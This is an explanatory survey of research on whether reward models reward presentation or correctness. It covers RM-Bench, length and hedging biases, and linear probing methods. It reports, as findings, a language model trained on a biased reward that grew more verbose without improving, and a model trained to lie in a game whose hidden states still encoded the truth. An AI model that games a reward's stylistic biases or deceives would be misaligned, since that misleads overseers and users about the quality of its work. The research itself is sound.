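# Do Reward Models Track Style or Correctness? What Probes of Their Representations Show

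## What is a reward model, and what would it mean for one to track style or correctness?

A reward model is a language model trained on human preferences to give each response to a prompt a single numerical score. Developers use these scores to train other language models or to choose among their outputs. It therefore matters whether the score tracks a response's style (its length, formatting and tone) or its correctness. Researchers have begun to study this question by examining the reward model's internal activations as well as its scores.

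*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) shows two answers to the prompt "Why do leaves change color in autumn?" The first opens with "Sure!", runs over several paragraphs with key phrases in bold, and attributes the red and purple colors to a made-up "autumn hormone" that trees release. The second explains in two plain sentences that plants stop producing chlorophyll as the days shorten, so other pigments become visible. FsfairX, an open reward model built on Meta's Llama 3, scored the wrong answer slightly higher (−3.0312) than the right one (−3.0468).

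The wrong answer scores higher by only 0.0156. This is about 1/64, the smallest difference between numbers of this size in bfloat16, a 16-bit format people often use to run such models.

### From text to a single number

To build a reward model, developers start from a pretrained transformer, a network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. They remove the output layer that makes this prediction and put a reward head in its place, a single linear layer that returns one number. The model then reads the prompt followed by the response, and each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, the hidden state. The head takes only the hidden state of the last token in the top layer, because in a left-to-right model no earlier token has access to the whole response. With h for this vector, w for the head's weights and b for a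 constant, the score is

r = w·h + b

In a typical reward model with eight billion parameters, h and w have 4,096 entries each. The dot product multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results.

The vector w defines one direction in the space of hidden states, the reward direction, and the score measures how far h extends along it. Responses A and B differ in score by w·(h_A − h_B), so they get the same score if their hidden states differ only in directions at right angles to w. The final hidden state may therefore contain a lot of information about a response that the head doesn't use.

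Two reward models can produce the same near tie even if they weight correctness very differently. Suppose h has only two entries, one for formatting and one for correctness, with the autumn-hormone answer at (1, 0) and the plain answer at (0, 1). The wrong answer wins by 0.02 whether the weights are (0.03, 0.01) or (3.02, 3.00). But if the formatting were equal, an error would lower the score by only 0.01 points with the first weights and by 3 points with the second. Real hidden states do not divide so neatly into formatting and correctness, but a near tie is ambiguous in the same way.

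The same ambiguity arises when the correct answer scores higher. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the reward model RM-Mistral-7B scored two answers to a question about mitochondria. A short correct answer received 1.23 and a long incorrect one received −0.92. The model could have favored the first answer because it was correct or because it was short.

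### What the training loss takes in

The training data consist of preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the one that an annotator preferred. The standard loss goes back to a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, derives it as follows. Each item i has a positive strength p_i, and the probability that i beats j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r turns this probability into sigmoid(r_i − r_j), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the annotator's choice:

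loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose an annotator chose the plain answer about the leaves. FsfairX's scores give a gap of −0.0156 and a probability of 0.496 for that choice. The loss is 0.701, slightly worse than the 0.693 of a coin toss. If training widened the gap to 2 in favour of the plain answer, the probability would rise to 0.88 and the loss would fall to 0.127. A gap of 2 in the wrong direction would give a loss of 2.127. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. This means that −3.03 is not in itself a bad score, and that b drops out of the loss.

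Because the formula doesn't include the annotator's reasons, any feature that helps predict the winner lowers the loss. Suppose the longer response wins 60 percent of the time. A model that responded only to length could score the longer response 0.405 higher, which would reduce its average loss from 0.693 to 0.673. Responding to correctness lowers the loss in the same way when annotators tend to choose correct answers.

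For each pair, gradient descent adds a multiple of (1 − sigmoid(gap)) × (h_chosen − h_rejected) to the head's weights, w. The update therefore includes the whole difference between the two hidden states, including any part that comes from formatting such as bold text. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Distance Distracts* that the size of the update grows with the distance between the hidden states as well as with the model's error. Two code solutions that differ by one fatal bug have nearly the same hidden state, so the pair barely changes the model even when the model ranks it wrongly, whereas a refusal and a compliant answer have hidden states that are far apart and change it a lot.

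The relation between distance and gradient size is exact for the head. For the rest of the network, it gives only an upper bound on the gradient, and that bound assumes smoothness. Consistent with this, Xie and colleagues found that gradients grew with distance among pairs with nearly equal error. On RewardBench, a widely used test set of preference pairs, the reasoning pairs had both the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. The pairs that best isolate correctness therefore tend to change the model least per training step.

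Developers use a reward model's score in several ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. Best-of-N selection requires no further training. The language model writes N candidates, and the highest-scoring one becomes the output. Developers also use reward models in place of human annotators. Shinoda and colleagues had reward models score five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, paired the highest with the lowest, and trained language models on the resulting preferences. Selection and labelling of this kind depend only on how the responses rank, so a lead of 0.0156 has the same effect as a much larger one.

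### Style, content and correctness

Style covers the features a writer can change while still saying the same thing, such as length, politeness, hedging and Markdown (markup for bold text, headings and lists). Content is what the response says. Correctness is the part of the content that one can check against a reference answer.

Researchers define style by different features, so a result about "style" is in practice a result about the features they measured. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, analysed votes from a website where visitors choose between two language models' answers, and counted tokens, headers, bold elements and lists. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the method to emoji and sentiment. Shinoda and colleagues count characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, and measure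 the share of a response's tokens that also occur in the prompt. Lambert, in lecture slides, includes tone and hedging, which are much harder to count.

Definitions of correctness vary too. For the benchmark *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) checked code with unit tests, mathematics against known answers, and factual chat by human verification. Huo and colleagues instead take their correctness labels from HelpSteer, a data set with ratings from 0 to 4, so their labels are judgements of degree. Correctness in prose is hard to treat as all or nothing. Even the "correct" answer about autumn leaves is slightly inaccurate, because it says that fading chlorophyll reveals the red pigments, called anthocyanins, when leaves mostly make these new in autumn.

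The cleanest comparisons vary either style or correctness and hold the other fixed. The two responses in a style-matched pair have the same style but differ in correctness, and a content-matched pair is the reverse. An example from Liu and colleagues about Schrödinger's cat nearly provides both. One sentence correctly describes the thought experiment as an illustration of quantum superposition. A second wrongly replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", and a third keeps that error and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the correct sentence 4.48, the incorrect one 4.47, and the longer incorrect one 4.66. The wrong word lowered the score by only 0.01, while the extra clause raised it by 0.19.

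The extra clause does add a little information, and longer responses usually do, which makes the effect of length hard to separate from that of content. Liu and colleagues made short versions of their responses by asking GPT-4o to summarise the detailed ones, which cut the average correct chat response from 351 tokens to 40. Summaries that much shorter inevitably leave out some of the content. In controlled experiments, Hu (2025), *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found that length influences evaluations through the amount of information in a response. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a worked explanation of a reasoning problem makes an answer both longer and better, and that their regression cannot separate the two effects.

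Structure can help in the same way, since a reader follows numbered steps more easily than a dense paragraph. Lambert goes further and argues that style is intertwined with the information itself. Hedging is the hardest case to classify, because it can be content or style. If a drug makes only some patients drowsy, "may cause drowsiness" is true and "causes drowsiness" is false, so the hedge is part of the content. But when a sound calculation ends with "I think the answer is probably 4", the hedge is closer to a mannerism.

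A reward model can therefore reasonably score longer or better-organised responses higher, but it is wrong to do so when the presentation outweighs an error, as it did in the autumn hormone example.

### Decodable, used, learned

The statement that a reward model "tracks" correctness could mean any of three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Tracking correctness could mean that correctness is decodable, so that a simple classifier can predict it from the model's hidden states better than a suitable baseline can, on responses outside the classifier's training data. Decodability shows that the model contains this information but implies little about the score. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) studied Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a language model that had not been trained as a reward model and so had no reward for such information to affect.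 A linear classifier on its hidden states still identified the reply that a person had preferred in about 61 percent of held-out pairs. The paper's first version had reported 84.5 percent for a linear classifier with the same model and data, so such figures depend heavily on how one builds and tests the classifier.

It could also mean that the reward depends on correctness, so that altering the model's internal representation of correctness changes the score. Decoding cannot establish this, so researchers have to intervene in the model and measure how the score changes.

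Saying that a reward model tracks correctness could also mean that preference training taught it to reward correctness. This is hard to establish because a reward model starts as a language model and keeps much of what that model learned. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama models gave relatively higher scores to words of individual achievement such as "success", and the Gemma models to words of attachment such as "love". The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models from both families on identical preference data with identical settings, so the preference data cannot explain the difference between those models. The underlying language models showed the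 same split in the probabilities they gave to these words.

Preference training can matter without creating a new feature. If the language model already represents bold text, training only has to add a head whose weights align with that representation. To tell whether training created a feature or only linked an existing one to the reward, researchers have to compare the reward model with the language model it was trained from.

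### Instruments for looking inside

A transformer is a stack of layers. The eight-billion-parameter reward models have 32 layers, and one with 70 billion parameters has 80. Each layer adds its output to a running vector, so the final h is a sum of contributions. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for analysing reward models, multiplies each contribution by w to show how much each layer adds to the score. Researchers can also read the hidden state after earlier layers to find out how early a property becomes decodable.

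The simple classifier in the definition of "decodable" is usually a linear probe. A researcher freezes the reward model, collects its hidden states for many labelled responses, and trains a linear classifier or regression to predict the labels from those states. A probe for a yes-or-no property has the same form as the reward head, a weight vector applied to h. But the head learns from preferences, together with the rest of the network, while the probe learns from the researcher's labels, so their weight vectors can point in quite different directions.

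A probe finds only what someone thought to label, and single entries of h are rarely easy to interpret. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothesis that would explain this difficulty. Under this hypothesis, called superposition, networks represent more features than their hidden states have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to separate these features. It learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each hidden state as a combination of a few of them. Researchers then infer what a direction represents from the texts that activate it, and its dot product with w gives the amount it adds to or subtracts from the score.

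Activation patching gives evidence about what causes the score. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, such as the two answers about autumn leaves, copies some of the activations from one run into the other, and measures how much the score changes. The results can contradict the sums above. In two open reward models, Nadaf found that the size of a component's contribution did not predict the effect of patching it, although the test covered only one preference pair for each quality.

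All of these methods need access to a model's weights, and the leading laboratories do not release the weights of the reward models they use in training. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from open models with a head that outputs a single number and between about 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a slightly wider range for reward models in general, from 350 million parameters upwards. Many of the open models are built on Llama 3 or Gemma 2, both from 2024. Christian (2025) compared ten open models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* and found substantial variation, even between models with similar training objectives. A result from one open model may therefore not hold for another, and outsiders cannot check whether it holds for the reward models behind the leading commercial systems.

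## Do reward models choose well-presented wrong answers over plain correct ones?

Many reward models do, although they usually rank the correct answer first when both answers are equally well presented. The main evidence comes from RM-Bench, which Liu and colleagues designed to test well-presented wrong answers against plain correct ones.

### Nine comparisons for each prompt

RM-Bench pairs each of its 1,327 prompts with one correct and one incorrect response. The prompts cover chat, mathematics, code and safety. Earlier benchmarks usually took the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weaker model, so a reward model could do well just by favouring the strong model's way of writing. Liu and colleagues largely removed this clue by having GPT-4o write both responses. In mathematics and code, they sampled several answers to each prompt and kept one that passed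 the checks and one that failed. In chat, they got GPT-4o to insert factual errors into its correct answers, and annotators confirmed that the errors were there.

For the safety prompts, "correct" instead means refusing a harmful request or answering a question that only sounds harmful, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. An uncensored version of Llama wrote the harmful replies.

GPT-4o tends to write detailed answers with Markdown. Liu and colleagues asked it to remove the Markdown from each response without changing the content, which gave a detailed plain-text version, and then to summarise that version, which gave a concise one. Pairing each of the three versions of the correct response with each of the three versions of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons. The correct response has the richer style (more detail, Markdown or both) in three comparisons, which form the Easy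 split. The styles match in the three Normal comparisons, and the incorrect response has the richer style in the three Hard ones. A reward model passes a comparison if it scores the correct response higher, so guessing would give 50% on every split.

The matching isn't perfect. Among detailed chat responses in plain text, the wrong ones average 406 tokens and the correct ones 351, so even a Normal comparison slightly favours the wrong answer if the reward model scores longer responses higher. Stripping the Markdown also cut the average correct safety response from 385 tokens to 172. Removing markup alone could hardly shorten it that much, so the rewriting probably dropped some content too.

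### Reading the three splits together

A reward model that scores below 50% on Hard may still respond to correctness. A model that responded only to style would score 100% on Easy, 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard, while one that ignored style would score about the same on all three.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the highest-scoring model in the original RM-Bench paper, and measured accuracy of 88.9% on Easy, 74.9% on Normal and 47.3% on Hard. The Normal score shows that correctness raises the reward when both answers have the same style. Accuracy drops almost 28 points from Normal to Hard, so giving the wrong answer the richer style reverses a correct ranking in roughly a quarter or more of comparisons.

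A simple calculation compares the sizes of the two effects. Suppose correctness raises the score by an amount that follows a bell curve across prompts, with mean c and standard deviation 1, and richer style always adds s. The correct response wins with probability Φ(c) on Normal, Φ(c + s) on Easy and Φ(c − s) on Hard, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For Skywork, the Normal score implies c = 0.67 and the Hard score implies s = 0.74, so richer style adds slightly more to the reward than correctness does on average. These values predict an Easy score of 92%, close to the 88.9% that Sun and colleagues measured. The calculation is crude because it treats four very different domains as one.

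Other unmodified models show the same ordering. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model from Google's Gemma 2 9B on a widely used preference data set, and it also did far worse when the wrong answer had the richer style.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 | Sun and colleagues |
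| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 91.9 | 73.8 | 33.9 | Sun and colleagues |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.8 | 79.7 | 52.4 | Shinoda and colleagues |
| New Gemma 2 9B model | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | Wang and colleagues |

By the same calculation, richer style raises Tulu-3-8B-RM's reward about 1.65 times as much as correctness does, and INF-ORM's reward about 0.93 times as much.

Sun and colleagues' main test covered six reward models, all built on Llama 3.1 8B. The models score between 73.3% and 75.8% on Normal, where the correct and wrong answers have the same style, but between 33.9% and 53.7% on Hard, where the wrong answer has the richer style. They therefore differ mainly in how much richer style adds to the reward.

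The averages also hide large differences between domains. In the original RM-Bench run, Skywork averaged 95.7% on safety, 69.5% on chat, 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on code. Its Hard score was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. Telling a refusal from a harmful answer is much easier than telling a working program from a buggy one, so safety raises the overall figures. If Skywork's Normal score on safety was close to its safety average, its Normal score across the other three domains was only about 68%. Some of its Hard failures therefore probably occur because the error barely changes the reward, so style determines the ranking.

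Making the model larger does not remove the problem. Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, with 340 billion parameters, scored 56.1% on Hard. Nvidia trained it to score correctness and verbosity separately, which should in principle keep the two apart. When Liu and colleagues plotted these scores, correct and incorrect responses separated clearly only in the safety domain and overlapped heavily in mathematics and code. The separate correctness score therefore did not make the model better at detecting errors in mathematics and code.

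### How far has the gap closed?

Average scores on RM-Bench have risen since 2024, when Skywork led with 70.1%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced eight reward models trained on 26 million curated preference pairs. The one built on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B averages 82.6%. The strongest 8B model in the series outperformed all earlier open reward models on RM-Bench and six other benchmarks, and in 2026 Wang and colleagues still described the series as the state of the art for robustness to length and formatting. Models that write out a verdict in words have reached similar scores, with J1-Llama-70B averaging 82.7% and the best version of RM-R1, which has 32 billion parameters, averaging 83.9%.

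The Easy split can't account for all of this improvement, because scores there were already near 90%. Even if the Qwen3-8B model scored 95% on Easy, its Normal and Hard scores would have to average 76%, compared with 61% for the 2024 Skywork model.

Where Hard scores are reported separately for recent models, they are less impressive. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models before applying their correction. The Skywork-V2 model built on Qwen3-1.7B scored highest on Hard, at 60.0%, and InternLM2-7B, a model from 2024, came close with 58.3%. These scores can be compared with each other but not with those from the original RM-Bench run, where InternLM2-7B scored only 45.1%. Shinoda and colleagues likewise measured 49.8% for FsfairX, which scored 43.3% in the original run. A lead of a few points is therefore weak evidence that one model is better when the scores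 come from different papers.

The same comparison includes a second test, built from Chatbot Arena votes, in which style conflicts with human preference. Skywork-V2 chose the response people preferred in only 22.9% of pairs, and the five models averaged 32.8%. This test measures agreement with human votes rather than correctness, but it shows that a better result on RM-Bench does not necessarily carry over to other cases where style conflicts with the target response.

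### Padded and hedged answers

RM-Bench changes length, detail and formatting together. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested length more directly on GSM8K, which contains grade-school mathematics problems. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 100 times on each problem and kept one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words. The same model then rewrote the correct solution more verbosely, at an average of 477 words. If length did not affect the ranking, a reward model would rank the concise and verbose correct solutions above the incorrect one equally often.

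None of the five reward models met this standard, but they did not all fail in the same way. An older model built on DeBERTa, a smaller kind of language model, ranked correct answers above incorrect ones no more often than chance when the correct answer was concise, and did so much more often when it was verbose. Several newer models ranked the correct answer first less often when it was verbose, so a shorter wrong answer could rank above it. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since developers had curated these models' training data to remove a preference for length. Alternatively, the rewriting may have made some solutions worse by adding repetition or new mistakes, which the newer models penalised.

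A reward model that prefers concise answers to mathematics problems may not prefer short answers in general. Fein and colleagues describe Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as overcorrected on the mathematics problems, but on RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark, its reward still rises with response length, with a rank correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. This positive correlation is not necessarily a bias, because longer responses in a mixed collection may also be better.

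Not every model favours rich presentation. In the original RM-Bench results, the chat model SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard, where the correct answer has the plainer style. Models usually score higher on Easy.

All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested were biased against hedged answers. The researchers took questions from four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning and compared direct answers ("The answer is …") with the same answers introduced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …". Hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, every model favoured the direct one.

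Fein and colleagues accept a small penalty for hedging a correct answer. Their ideal ranking, from best to worst, is confident and correct, hedged and correct, hedged and wrong, then confident and wrong. The models depart from this ranking by favouring confident wrong answers over hedged wrong ones, and sometimes over hedged correct ones.

In a related test, researchers labelled each answer as low, medium or high confidence and checked whether reward models favoured higher confidence on the questions the models could answer correctly. The rank correlation was 0.35 for the best model and practically zero for the DeBERTa model. The effect of expressed confidence on the reward therefore depends only weakly on whether that confidence is justified.

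RM-Bench largely holds constant the differences in style between language models, because GPT-4o wrote most of its responses. Fein and colleagues also studied these differences. They measured how typical each response was of a particular language model's writing, relative to others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. These correlations are harder to interpret than the GSM8K results, since some language models may write better answers than others.

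### Human votes and verified answers

Developers train reward models to predict human preferences, and a model that agrees more with people might also be better at picking correct answers. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that measures the two abilities separately.

The first part has 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, cast by 6,120 people on responses from 20 language models. The second has 2,555 prompts from established tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. For each prompt, one language model wrote 32 responses, and an automatic check marked each as correct or incorrect. The reward model then has to pick the correct response from pairs that contain one of each. The language model made these mistakes by itself, whereas the factual errors in RM-Bench's chat responses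 were inserted deliberately.

Frick and colleagues included a baseline that always picks the longer response. It agreed with 59.8% of human votes, slightly more than the 59.1% for Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, a reward model trained to resist such biases. On verified answers, the baseline was correct only 46% of the time and OffsetBias 64%. Two methods that match human votes about equally well can therefore differ by 18 points in how often they pick the right answer. On programming tasks, the longer response was correct only 31% of the time, so favouring length is worse than guessing.

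A reward model can agree with most votes and still depend strongly on length. Eurus-RM-7B agreed with 62.0% of all votes, but with only 39.8% of those in which the shorter response won. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward agreed with 59.3% of all votes and with 62.7% of those in which the shorter response won.

The two abilities can still improve together. INF-ORM scores 64.2% on the votes and 64.4% on verified answers, while the Skywork-V2 model built on Qwen3-8B scores 70.6% and 75.1%.

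To find out which measure matters more, Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and asked Chatbot Arena visitors to compare the results. A reward model's agreement with votes predicted its version's popularity better than its accuracy on verified answers did. Adjusting popularity for style slightly reduced the advantage of the vote-based measure but did not change the correlations for verified answers. Nine reward models provide only limited evidence, and there were exceptions. For example, OffsetBias agreed with fewer votes than Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, yet visitors clearly preferred the language model trained with OffsetBias.

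### When is a preference for presentation a mistake?

Layout and detail can make an answer more useful, so a reward model whose scores didn't reflect them would predict people's preferences poorly. On this view, the effect of style on scores is a mistake only when it puts a wrong answer above a correct one.

This defence is somewhat persuasive even for Hard comparisons in chat. The concise correct answers are only about a tenth as long as the detailed wrong ones, and some readers might reasonably prefer the detail despite a minor error. The defence is much less persuasive in mathematics and code, where a wrong final result or a program that fails its tests is of little use however well the response is laid out. Skywork's Hard scores were also lowest in those two domains.

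Some changes in presentation add no information but can still lower a reward model's accuracy. When Sun and colleagues added minor markers of politeness to the incorrect responses in one test, without making them more useful, Skywork's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%.

Favouring good presentation may be defensible if a reward model often cannot tell which answer is correct, because presentation could be a clue to quality among the responses in its training data. That clue becomes less reliable once developers use the reward to train a language model, which can learn to improve the presentation without improving the answer. In the BIASREDUCER experiments, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B using rewards from the unmodified RM-Mistral-7B. The average response grew from 274 to 331 words, and another language model's rating of unnecessary verbosity rose from 0.53 to 0.74. Its rating of quality,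 on a scale from 1 to 10, rose only from 4.24 to 4.29. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, responses grew less, from 301 to 318 words, and quality rose more, from 3.85 to 4.02.

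## How can a probe tell style from content when the two go together in the data?

When correct answers tend to be longer, a probe trained to detect correctness can score well by detecting length, so its accuracy on ordinary data cannot show which of the two it detects. Researchers therefore test probes on responses where style and correctness do not go together, such as short correct answers and long incorrect ones, and measure how well style alone predicts the labels.

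### Building a probe

To build a linear probe for correctness, a researcher needs one hidden state per labelled response, most for training and the rest for testing.

Each hidden state comes from a particular token and layer. In a reward model the obvious choice is the last token at the top layer, because the reward head takes its input from there, and Fein and colleagues use it. The main alternative is to average over all tokens, and neither choice is always better. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) found that averaging gave trained classifiers no advantage and made results less stable across layers, but *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) got its best results by averaging.

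Testing a probe on every layer and reporting the best test score makes the probe look better than it is, because the best of many noisy results is partly luck. Di Cicco (2026) avoided this in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, which predicts whether a small language model will write a working program. For each of 50 different training sets, he chose the layer by splitting that set further, and only then used the test data. Layer 30 was chosen 16 times and layer 29 was chosen 13 times, so the exact layer mattered little.

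The test data must also be independent of the training data. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) describes two errors that inflated his earlier results. He had split the data at random, so examples built from the same question ended up in both the training and test sets. He had also tested a classifier of response pairs with the preferred response always first, and the classifier had learned to favor that position. Splitting by question and scoring both orders removed the errors.

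There are two common ways to construct the probe itself. Logistic regression gives each response a probability of being correct:

P(correct) = sigmoid(v·h + c)

Training sets the weights v and the constant c to minimise the average of −log P(true label), usually with a penalty on large weights. The held-out test is essential because, when each hidden state has 4,096 entries, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 training responses perfectly, even if their labels are random.

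The other construction uses the difference of class means. The researcher averages the hidden states of the correct responses, subtracts the average for the incorrect ones, and scales the resulting vector to unit size:

p = normalise(mean h₊ − mean h₋)

A response's score is then p·h. Researchers often summarise these scores with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

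### A worked example

Suppose a data set has 500 correct responses, 80% of them long, and 500 incorrect responses, 80% of them short. The table compares a probe that detects only length with a probe that detects correctness 80% of the time, whatever the length.

| Responses | Number | Length-only probe | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and correct | 400 | 100% | 80% |
| Short and incorrect | 400 | 100% | 80% |
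| Short and correct | 100 | 0% | 80% |
| Long and incorrect | 100 | 0% | 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 80% | 80% |

Both probes score 80% overall, and they score about the same on a random held-out sample because it has the same proportions. If the researcher tests them on equal numbers of responses from all four groups, the length-only probe falls to 50%. On the short correct and long incorrect responses, where length and correctness conflict, it scores 0%.

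*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how well one yes-or-no label predicts another. If β is the share of correct responses that are long minus the share of incorrect responses that are long, the long-or-short label alone reaches an AUROC of 1/2 + β/2. Here β is 0.6 and the AUROC is 0.8. If the hidden states contained nothing about correctness beyond this label, no probe could do better, apart from chance variation. A higher score therefore shows that they contain something more, but a lower score doesn't rule this out. The extra information might still be stylistic, such as the exact number of tokens.

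A probe can depend on length even when the hidden states encode correctness perfectly. Suppose the hidden state h has two entries. The first is 5 for a long response and 0 for a short one, and the second is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. If the first entry averages 4 for correct responses and 1 for incorrect ones, the difference of class means, before scaling, is (3, 1). A probe with these weights gives a long incorrect response, (5, 0), a score of 15 and a short correct one, (0, 1), a score of 1. It ranks the incorrect response higher in every such pair, although a probe that used only the second entry would make no mistakes.

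Logistic regression can find that better solution, but a penalty on large weights pulls it towards length, because a small weight on length has a large effect. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) proposes rescaling the hidden states first, so that all directions vary equally and independently. This often made probes more robust, and the researcher doesn't need to know which correlation is misleading the probe. In the two-entry example, whitening makes the difference of means put all its weight on correctness. Real hidden states are noisier, so the correction is less complete.

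A probe can also succeed when the property it is meant to detect is missing from the representations. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports an experiment on representations that lacked the target feature but contained another one. Probe accuracy was about 50% when the two features were uncorrelated in the data and rose as the correlation grew. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that accurate concept classifiers often relied heavily on features that merely accompanied the concept.

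If every correct response in the training data were long, the labels would fit both correctness and length, and a probe could learn to detect either. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied such a case with a game in which a language model should tell an ally the truth about a secret bit and lie about it to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the game requires are always the same. He trained Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time, then fitted a probe for the true bit on conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, this probe's AUROC was 0.006, while a probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same hidden states. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, but its score still shows that the true bit was decodable, so the first probe's low score did not mean that the model no longer represented the truth.

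### Matched pairs and balanced tests

Pairs of responses with the same content but different styles help to test whether a probe detects style. If a researcher strips only the Markdown from a response, a probe that separates the two versions cannot be relying on what the response says. Fein and colleagues built their hedging probe in a similar way, from direct and hedged versions of the same answers. However, the hedged version always adds the same seven-word phrase, so the versions also differ in length, and a probe might respond to that phrase without responding to hedging in general.

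Style-matched pairs hold style fixed and vary correctness, so they test a claim about correctness. They rule out only the features that the researcher matched, and the match may be imperfect, as it is for length in RM-Bench.

Comparing two responses to the same question also rules out the question's difficulty as an explanation for the probe's accuracy. Kirin probed a language model's hidden states from the first 48 tokens of its reasoning on logic puzzles, before it had stated an answer, and predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. On a further 1,164 questions, simple facts about the question and the model's confidence in its own tokens together predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did. But when Kirin compared a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, so difficulty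 could not explain the whole result.

A balanced two-by-two test set contains equal numbers of long correct, long incorrect, short correct and short incorrect responses. It rules out length as an explanation for accuracy above 50%, and if the training set is balanced too, length doesn't help predict correctness during training. Accuracy should still be reported separately for each group, because a probe that scores 50% overall may be at chance in every group or may be classifying responses entirely by length.

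Kim, In and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, studied a language model that carries out tasks in several steps. They trained linear probes for correctness on error-free histories, then tested the probes only on cases where a step could not be both correct and coherent with the earlier steps. Some test steps fluently continued an earlier mistake, while others corrected it and so contradicted the preceding text. The probes scored at or below chance, ranking the fluent mistakes at least as high as the corrections.

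Kim and colleagues conclude that hidden states represent coherence with the preceding text rather than correctness, but their result supports a conclusion only about the probes they trained. In error-free histories, a coherent step is usually also correct, so the training data did little to train the probes to separate the two. Probes trained on cases where coherence and correctness conflict might have done better, as Jayabahu's did.

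### Varying how much content two styles share

Conflict tests show what happens at the extremes, whereas Liu, Du and colleagues varied the strength of the confound in steps (*Style or Content?*, 2026). They trained a classifier to identify which English translation of the Bible a text came from. The translations express the same passages in different styles. When each translation in the training data covers different passages, the classifier can succeed by recognising the passage.

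They measure overlap as

α = 1 − I(C;S) / H(S)

C is the passage, S is the style, H(S) is the uncertainty about the style, and I(C;S) is how much knowing the passage reduces that uncertainty. At α = 0 the passage determines the style, and at α = 1 every passage occurs in every style, so the passage carries no information about the style.

With two translations, a classifier trained at α = 0 scored 94.9% on test data of the same kind but only 55.3% on fully shared passages (α = 1). A classifier trained at α = 1 scored 86.7% on data of its own kind and between 85.9% and 88.6% at every other level. The classifier trained at α = 0 had therefore learned much less about style, despite its higher score on data like its training set. Training at α = 0.4 raised the score on fully shared passages to 75.5%, still below the 86.7% from training at α = 1.

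Liu, Du and colleagues then froze each classifier and measured how much content remained in its internal representation. They trained linear maps to match a passage in one translation with the same passage in another. The maps matched passages correctly more than 70% of the time for classifiers trained at α = 0 and less than 10% of the time at α = 1. Content was easy to recover from all the classifiers at first, but those trained with more overlap lost it faster.

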